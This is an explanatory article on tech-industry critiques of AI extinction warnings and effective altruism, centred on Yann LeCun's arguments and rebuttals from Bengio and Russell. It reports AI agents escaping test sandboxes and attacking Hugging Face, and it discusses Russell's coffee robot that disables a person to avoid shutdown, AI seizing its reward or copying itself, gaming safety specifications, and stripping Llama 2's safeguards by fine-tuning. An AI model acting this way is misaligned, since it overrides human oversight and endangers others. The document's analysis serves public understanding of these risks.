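# Industry critiques of AI existential-risk concerns and effective altruism

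## What the AI extinction warnings and effective altruism are

The heads of several of the most advanced artificial intelligence companies have publicly warned that the technology could cause human extinction. Other industry leaders reject the warning, including Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Some of these critics call the warning mistaken, and others call it self-serving or harmful. Many blame effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. The dispute began in earnest in 2023 and peaked in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and the chief executives of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI called for slower development.

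The warnings concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survived but could never again decide anything important for themselves. Some people use the term more loosely. According to Obsolete's late 2024 newsletter essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, took it to mean "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". A severe pandemic would meet that description without threatening the species.

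### The argument for extinction risk

The argument is older than the companies. The best-known version is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In outline, the argument has four steps.

1. AI becomes more capable than people. Companies keep improving their systems until one of them reaches superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The last stretch could go quickly, because a system that is good at AI research can help to build its successor, and the successor will be better at the same research. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.
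2. Its goals are not reliably ours. Developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They adjust a very large number of internal values until the system's behaviour scores well in training, and a system can score well for reasons its makers never intended. One that has learned to help people and one that has learned to please whoever is grading it may behave identically until they meet a situation that training did not cover. The work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want goes by the name of alignment.
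3. It gains the means to resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has money and computers to work with, and keeps its goal unchanged. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. If it can also break into computers and persuade people, it may be able to act on that reason.
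4. People lose control. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Extinction could follow because people were in the way, or because the system used up what they need to live.

None of these steps requires a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Obsolete compares the situation to the way people treat other animals, often as tools or afterthoughts.

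Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, say parts of this are already visible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. On alignment, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As examples of AI resisting control, the labs point to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, systems that take actions by themselves such as running code or browsing, broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. The two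 sides disagree about whether these incidents support the argument or only resemble what it describes.

People in the industry also worry about dangers other than loss of control. Amodei lists it alongside the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Schmidt has stressed misuse by bad actors far more than systems escaping human control. The difference affects policy. According to Obsolete, people who worry mainly about misuse tend to favour racing China to build advanced AI first, while those who expect a loss of control by default tend to want everybody to stop.

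### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began as an argument about charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating ethics like a mathematics problem and working out which causes saved the most lives per dollar. According to Quillette (2023), the name came later, when MacAskill and more than a dozen others, tired of the label "do-gooder", spent two months on polling and debate. They voted for the Center for Effective Altruism over alternatives such as the Effective Utilitarian Community and the Big Visions Network.

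Effective altruism differs from ordinary philanthropy by ranking causes against one another. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how the movement's members understand and justify their giving.

The same kind of calculation led part of the movement away from global poverty. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority, is based on expected value. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth, on average, a million lives, more than most charities can hope to save. Berkey, an early effective altruist, told the student magazine 34th Street (2026) that on those terms global poverty becomes "a rounding error".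 Longtermists recognized some real dangers early. They had identified biosecurity as an existential risk by 2014, and in the years before COVID-19 the movement's largest funder gave $40 million to Johns Hopkins University and other institutions for research on pandemic preparedness. AI has since overtaken biosecurity, and 34th Street reports that it now receives much of the movement's money.

A person can fear AI without being a longtermist, though. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years only has to care about people alive now to be worried, and the September 2026 warnings were mostly about near-term catastrophe.

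Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded the pandemic grants. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who have donated over $1 billion through it to causes linked to effective altruism, according to New Humanist. Sam Bankman-Fried was another large donor to such causes. MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT, and persuaded him to earn a great deal of money and give it away. Bankman-Fried built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a fortune that peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion. He put some of it into politics, and in 2022 a political action committee he had set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*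 (2022). FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The scandal led many adherents to drop the name, but giving continued. A Compact essay hostile to the movement puts the 2025 spending of six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion. The membership is fairly uniform. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, about 70% of respondents leaned left, 75% were white and 68.8% were men, and their average age was 32.

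Effective altruism has ties to the frontier labs through staff, funding and marriage. Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety, because they believed AI could do enormous good but could also destroy humanity. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Directors with links to the movement were on that board when it briefly dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

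Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but the labs' ties to the movement are real, and critics have good reason to ask about them. These ties show who knew and paid whom, but not that the movement directs the labs or that its members invented the worry about AI. Sam Altman was writing about extinction from AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

### The statement of May 2023

The first wave of warnings came within about half a year of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month moratorium on developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no moratorium followed. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks.

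On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported over 350 signatories. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of the three leading labs, all signed. So did Hinton, Microsoft chief technology officer Kevin Scott and Bill Gates, who no longer held a formal role at Microsoft. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming out" for industry leaders and said many of them had voiced such fears only in private.

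The one-sentence statement was easy to sign because it gave no probability, date or proposal, and signatories could keep building AI without contradicting it. Critics developed most of their case in response to the statement and the lobbying that followed.

Over the next year and a half, the chief executives became more optimistic. Altman had written in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and Obsolete found no mention of extinction in his September 2024 essay on the future of AI. Amodei published a long essay that autumn on how well things could go. Public warnings came more often from people leaving the companies. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that "shiny products" had taken precedence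 over safety, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was "in peril".

### September 2026

The second wave had been building over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said in a public letter that industry and government "may need the option to buy time". The signatories included Amodei, Meta executives and OpenAI researchers, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed.

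On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher with a background in mathematics, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread in full.

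He also addressed why people who believed this would keep building advanced AI. He said many OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff had, but thought nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build it first. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs on the pace of development, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

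The next day, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before his shares there would have vested. He therefore no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so.

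Colleagues backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

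The thread reached far more people than any earlier resignation announcement. The Associated Press reported that it reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Two days after the resignation, it had more than 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Leike's post had drawn 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million.

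Coxon's argument was hardly new, so something else must explain the difference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points to timing. By September, he writes, a majority of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and a public already angry at the industry was ready to listen. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about whether he was right.

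Amodei's essay followed on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the start of recursive self-improvement across the industry. The other was an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having asked them to. A swarm with the same faults and greater abilities, he feared, could within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

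- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

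Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their dangers, he said, was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argued that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He did not use "pacing" to mean halting training.

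Altman's position began shifting earlier than the headlines implied. In July, CBS News had already listed him among the supporters of pacing. The week Coxon resigned, he told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

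Altman published a longer post on 13 September, which Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* covers most fully. Altman named two outcomes to avoid: humanity losing control of the future to AI, and one company or country using an extremely powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else. He disclosed that OpenAI now drew up explicit "safety cases" before major training runs, whereas earlier safety rules had dealt mostly with the release of finished models. He wrote that "pacing" did not mean "stopping". Agreements between rival companies to hold back may break competition law, and Amodei wanted the US government to permit them, but Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

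He meant that literally. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. President Trump rejected an international slowdown, and members of his administration attacked effective altruism by name.

Both chief executives have since gone further. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Also on 30 November, Altman called for limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

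### The critics

The critics have money or careers riding on AI, and so do the people who issue the warnings. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. These are the critics who matter most in what follows:

- Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom signed the 2023 statement. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, a start-up betting that AI needs a different design from the large language model, the kind of neural network, trained to predict text, behind systems such as ChatGPT.
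- Andrew Ng co-founded the research group Google Brain and the online course company Coursera. He now runs DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build with AI, and AI Fund, which starts and finances companies that do.
- Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the vast majority of the processors used to train large AI models. Its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.
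- Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design underlying today's language models, is chief executive of Cohere. It sells such models to businesses, in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds stakes in many AI companies. He has sided with effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, named in mockery of effective altruism, that wants technology developed as fast as possible.
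- David Sacks is a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported. "Doomer" is a dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction.

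## Yann LeCun's case that current AI is not a route to takeover

Yann LeCun accepts that machines will one day be smarter than people. He said there was "no question" about it at a press event in Paris in June 2023, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, but he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He holds both views because he thinks today's kind of AI cannot become smarter than people, and that people will be able to control the kind that can. His doubts about language models and sudden leaps concern when dangerous AI could arrive, while his views on dominance, design and engineering concern whether a machine smarter than people would be dangerous.

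### What language models lack

Large language models learn from text, and LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what an animal knows. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he gives the example of a teenager who has never sat behind a steering wheel and learns to drive in about 20 hours. The best self-driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of practice runs in simulation, and still drove less reliably. LeCun argues that the teenager learns faster because he already has an internal model of how the world works, called a world model. The teenager may never have driven on snow, but he knows it is slippery and can guess what happens if he takes a bend too fast.

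On this view, planning depends on prediction, because a system that cannot foresee the results of its actions has no good way to choose among them. It is hard to see how such a system could outmanoeuvre humanity. LeCun told reporters in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control people, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the South Korean outlet iNews24. In April that year he had been blunter, telling an audience in the United States that "AI sucks" and that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

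LeCun also has a mathematical argument, which he put on his lecture slides in 2023. Suppose that each token a model produces (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a redesign. The formula holds if errors are independent and permanent, but recent systems break both conditions. A model can go back and correct a mistake, and an agent that runs its own code gets feedback when the code fails. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had to complete a long series of steps, which should almost never work if every error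 were permanent.

Yoshua Bengio, who calls LeCun a friend, thinks the argument about what language models really understand is a distraction. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024, he wrote that the question to ask is "What can the AI achieve?" He granted that chatbots at the time reasoned and planned worse than people. He suggested that the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Two months later OpenAI released o1, its first model trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering, which was at least a step in that direction.

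Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has argued publicly with LeCun for years, partly agrees with him here. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he called language models "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human abilities in all areas). He said nobody yet knew what the other pieces were, but he advised against complacency because many research groups were already building agents with language models as components. Such agents would not necessarily have the same limits as the language models they contain.

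### Progress by small steps

In Seoul LeCun also argued that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. In 2023 he had similarly called the idea that people could accidentally create a superintelligence that escapes before anyone notices "just preposterous", according to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023).

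Bengio answers that skill in AI research alone might be enough to set off recursive self-improvement. The owner of a system that matched the best human researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies nonstop, and Bengio thinks going from human-level AI to superintelligence might then take months. AI could then gain skill in other fields, including robotics, where he agrees it lags.

LeCun left room for this reply when he told the reporters in Seoul that today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Much of AI research consists of mathematics and software development. By the time he spoke, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Dario Amodei was already attributing that summer's faster progress to AI's help in building its successors. LeCun can still argue that experiments,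 chips and power stations take time, however quickly the code is written. Those delays would slow an acceleration, but I know of no calculation by him of how much.

Slow progress is not necessarily safe either. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described a gradual loss of control in which organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper and because their competitors are doing the same.

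### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun made his best-known argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that people "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". In their view, intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them. Animals try to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, have no such instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

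Much of the essay's evidence comes from zoology. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest.

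This argument is a good answer to the fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine will start to want power, as an ambitious primate does. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) places that fear at the centre of modern AI horror stories. It says people can live with a machine that knows a lot as long as it doesn't want anything.

In a 2019 Facebook thread below LeCun's post of the essay, Russell argued that a robot does not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. In his example, a robot's only reward is one point for fetching coffee, and a person will switch it off along the way with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it can disable the person first without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1. A robot that maximises its expected reward will disable the person, however small p is,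 because it cannot fetch the coffee while it is off.

LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. He said nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and engineers would add more if those proved inadequate. He also argued that a machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win, given similar computing power. Zador added that attacking people to get coffee would be risky because they would retaliate.

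LeCun's objection is that nobody would build the robot, not that Russell's arithmetic is wrong. Russell answered that LeCun's own employer, Facebook, had done something like it. For years Facebook had chosen what to show people by how likely they were to click, and its system, though not clever, was powerful because it reached billions of people. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. Both had a point. Facebook picked a bad goal, but could correct it because a recommendation system, unlike the coffee robot, does not resist correction.

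Orangutans show that intelligence can exist without ambition, but training could still produce an AI that has both. Language models in particular learn by imitating people, who have goals that evolved, and Russell told the Senate that the models might absorb "all-too-human goals in the process".

In his Senate statement, Bengio gives three ways a system could end up with a harmful goal. Someone could tell it to preserve itself above all else. Its developers could fail to instil the safety constraints they intended, because nobody knows how to do that reliably. Or it could come to treat the reward it received in training as the goal, and take control from its operators to keep the reward coming. LeCun said in 2023 that AI would still run in a data centre "with an off switch", but Bengio argues that an advanced system might copy itself elsewhere, as computer worms do, or earn its developers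 so much that they would not want to turn it off.

### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun also proposes a different kind of machine, using an approach he calls objective-driven AI. He described it in a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). Whereas a language model produces an answer one token at a time, LeCun's machine would consider possible courses of action, predict where each one leads, and choose the one that best meets objectives its designers have set.

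It has six modules: a configurator, perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor and a short-term memory. Faced with a task such as making crêpes, which is Meta AI's own example, it would work roughly like this:

1. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, so that perception looks for the flour and ignores the wallpaper.
2. Perception estimates the current state of the kitchen from cameras and other sensors.
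3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. The world model predicts the states those actions would lead to. Because the world is uncertain, it does this for several possible futures.
5. The cost module gives each predicted state a single number for how bad it is. Part of that number is the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and training cannot change. It covers immediate discomfort and any breach of coded rules of behaviour, which are the guardrails. The rest comes from the critic, a trainable part that estimates future intrinsic cost.
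6. The actor adjusts its plan to bring the total down and tries again. Every module is differentiable, meaning that the machine can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, so it can improve a plan step by step instead of guessing.
7. The machine carries out the first action only, looks at the result and starts again. The short-term memory keeps track of states and costs throughout.

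The world model predicts the next state from the current state and action, s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), and the actor searches for the actions a(0), a(1) and so on that minimise the sum of the costs C(s(t)) over the plan. Engineers have long controlled machinery in a similar way, called model-predictive control. LeCun's version also plans at several levels. In the cook's case, the upper level sets mixing the ingredients as a condition, and the lower level computes the hand movements that meet it.

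The world model is the hard part, and LeCun wants it to learn mostly by watching video. In slides from an April 2022 talk, LeCun (2022) explains that a machine that learns from rewards gets a few bits of information now and then, while one that predicts missing parts of a video gets millions of bits per example. Predicting every pixel would waste most of that effort. A driver, for example, needs to know what the other cars will do, but not where each leaf by the road will be. So LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns a stretch of video into an abstract summary, another does the same for the next stretch, and a predictor learns to predict the second summary from the first. Training has to keep both summaries informative, because otherwise the encoders could make every summary identical and the predictor would always be right.

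AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is trying to build such world models with $1.03 billion from investors, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It is unclear what the company will sell. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) adds that the company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even suppliers to such companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on, and suggests the companies may be keeping quiet so that rivals cannot copy them.

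### Whether the guardrails solve the problem

LeCun claims such a machine would be safe because it could act only in ways that satisfy its guardrails, since it chooses every action by minimising an objective function that includes them. Language models have no equivalent mechanism. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, but that other people can reverse this with further fine-tuning. Bengio told the Senate that researchers had spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety protections from Llama 2, which Meta released while LeCun was its chief AI scientist.

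An explicit objective would be an improvement. Russell complains that with language models "we don't even know what their objectives are", whereas people could at least read the part of the objective they had written for LeCun's machine, though they would have trouble deciding what to write.

The cost module receives a predicted state of the world as a long list of numbers that the machine has learned to use, none of which is labelled "someone is in pain". To build a guardrail against hurting people, engineers could show people thousands of scenes, ask them which ones contain an injured person, train a network on the answers and freeze it. The actor would then search for plans that the frozen network scores as harmless. Some of these plans would be harmless, but others would score well because they led to situations unlike the training scenes, where the network was wrong. A better planner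 searches more widely and finds more of these errors. The critic has the same weakness because it must also evaluate futures unlike any it has learned from.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that LeCun's paper leaves this technical problem unsolved. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes that is sympathetic to LeCun's design, suggests changes to the architecture that might deal with the problem.

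Writing the guardrails in plain language would not solve the problem. Bengio's 2024 essay describes a machine with a main goal G and a safety specification S, where S can only approximate what people mean. If G is easy to reach under every reading of S, nothing goes wrong. If G is hard to reach, the machine has to look for a way to satisfy both, and may find one that meets the wording of S but not its intent. Companies hire lawyers to do this with tax law. Legislators respond by closing the loopholes one at a time, and Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do that with a superintelligence.

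Two features of LeCun's proposal fit badly with his other arguments. Meta AI's description gives "damage to the agent" as its first example of discomfort. Designers have an obvious reason to include it, because a robot that ignores damage will soon break. But it means the hard-wired intrinsic cost contains a drive towards self-preservation, which the 2019 essay said AI did not need. The intrinsic cost is also immutable, so that training cannot erode it, whereas LeCun said in the 2019 thread that people would keep machines safe by updating their objectives whenever bad effects appeared. Engineers could replace the module, but by Russell's reasoning, a machine that plans to keep its present cost low has a reason to prevent the replacement, unless its designers have also found a way to write willingness to be corrected into the cost.

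LeCun's proposal therefore assumes that someone has solved the problem of specifying goals. It provides a clearer place in the system for the solution, which may matter, but the 2022 description mentions the behavioural constraints only in a parenthesis. The same text calls training world models perhaps the main challenge in AI for the coming decades, and leaves open how to train the critic and the configurator. A machine that plans ahead to minimise a fixed cost function is also closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is, so if AMI Labs succeeds, the argument LeCun rejects will apply more directly to his machines than to the language models he calls a dead end.

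### The jet engine comparison

LeCun says questions like these come too soon. In Paris in 2023, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had one yet, and engineers later made turbojets "incredibly reliable and safe". When OpenAI announced that summer that it would try to solve alignment within four years, he objected that nobody "solves" safety for jets, cars or rockets, and that engineers make them safe through continual refinement. In Seoul he went further and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet.

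This is mostly right as a description of how flying became safe. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they built aircraft. But that process depended on people outside the plane surviving each failure, and on wreckage that stayed where it fell while investigators examined it. LeCun and Russell disagree about whether AI failures will be like that. There would be no second attempt if the first serious loss of control were permanent, but LeCun's method could work well if small failures come first and resemble the large ones.

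Russell draws a different lesson from aviation. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power stations and medicines must show regulators that their products are safe before release, and he wants the same for advanced AI. LeCun said in 2023 that it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can license products and leave laboratories alone, but products and research are harder to separate when a system can do damage during testing.

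LeCun's case also relied on developers being careful. In 2023 he said people were "not stupid enough" to give vast power to systems without testing them thoroughly in sandboxes, closed environments for trying out software. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that by October 2026 LeCun was calling the labs' sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed". He meant this as a criticism of the labs, but it also weakens his earlier assurance.

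### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the "too early" argument in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a real problem one day, but nobody had landed on Mars yet, and any work on it now would be guesswork. In 2019, LeCun similarly wrote to Russell and Bengio that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

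Russell answered in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) by changing the comparison to a world investing heavily in a plan to move everyone to Mars, where nobody had considered what they would breathe there. Bengio objects that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and nobody knows when human-level AI will come. He adds that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, had expected its abilities to be decades away.

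Ng's comparison was reasonable in 2015 but is much weaker now, because companies sell autonomous agents, some of which have attacked other companies' computers unprompted, and safety researchers have real systems to study. The argument was still plausible in 2023, when even Amodei thought a pause premature. LeCun's more modest claim about dates has lasted. In May 2026 he said that today's tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and would not bring human-level AI "for quite a while", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. He had reason to remind readers of the field's long history of optimism. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do.

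"Quite a while" is hard to test. Bengio told senators in 2023 that he, Hinton and LeCun all expected human-level AI within a few years to a few decades, a range that covers almost the whole dispute. In May 2026 he warned that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity with extinction within 10 years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Even if human-level AI does take decades and LeCun is right about the timing, Ng may still be wrong about when to start work.

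### LeCun's record of predictions

Some of LeCun's predictions are definite enough to check, and the one that most clearly failed dates from January 2022. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast that everyone knows an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn this from text because no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. LeCun's defenders can say that his example was itself in print by then and that later models also learned from images, so one right answer does not prove a general grasp of physics. But LeCun chose the example himself and said that language models would never learn it.

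The 2023 argument from accumulating errors has also held up badly, at least as a forecast, because people found ways to let models check and repair their work. In June 2023 LeCun described language models as a passing fad, which looks wrong so far. In January 2025 he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the current approach had perhaps three to five years left, which means until 2028 to 2030, before nobody sensible would use it as the centre of an AI system.

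LeCun's more accurate predictions concern what language models would need added to them. He said in 2022 that more data and bigger models would not be enough, and some of the largest gains since late 2024 have come from training models to reason and giving them tools. He argued early that machines need to model the physical world, and others have since made the same argument. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. According to Tech Times, researchers close to LeCun reported in preprints in May 2026 that current models remain brittle, although they have an interest in finding that. LeCun also correctly predicted in 2023 that machines would not outsmart people at everything within the next three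 years.

LeCun may be right that AI needs a world model but wrong that the industry must abandon its methods to build one. A rival company, World Labs, released a world model in September 2026 that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and the company says it will help robots plan. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as an autoregressive diffusion transformer, so, like a language model, it generates what comes next from what came before, and it improves with more computing power.

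## Jensen Huang's and Marc Andreessen's case against slowing down

Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen think that companies should build AI quickly and make it safe along the way, and that slowing down would itself do harm. Their argument is about pace, so it doesn't depend on Yann LeCun's doubt that today's AI could take over anything. Huang and Andreessen both oppose new restrictions, but they disagree about China and about how much effort safety deserves.

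### Huang before September 2026

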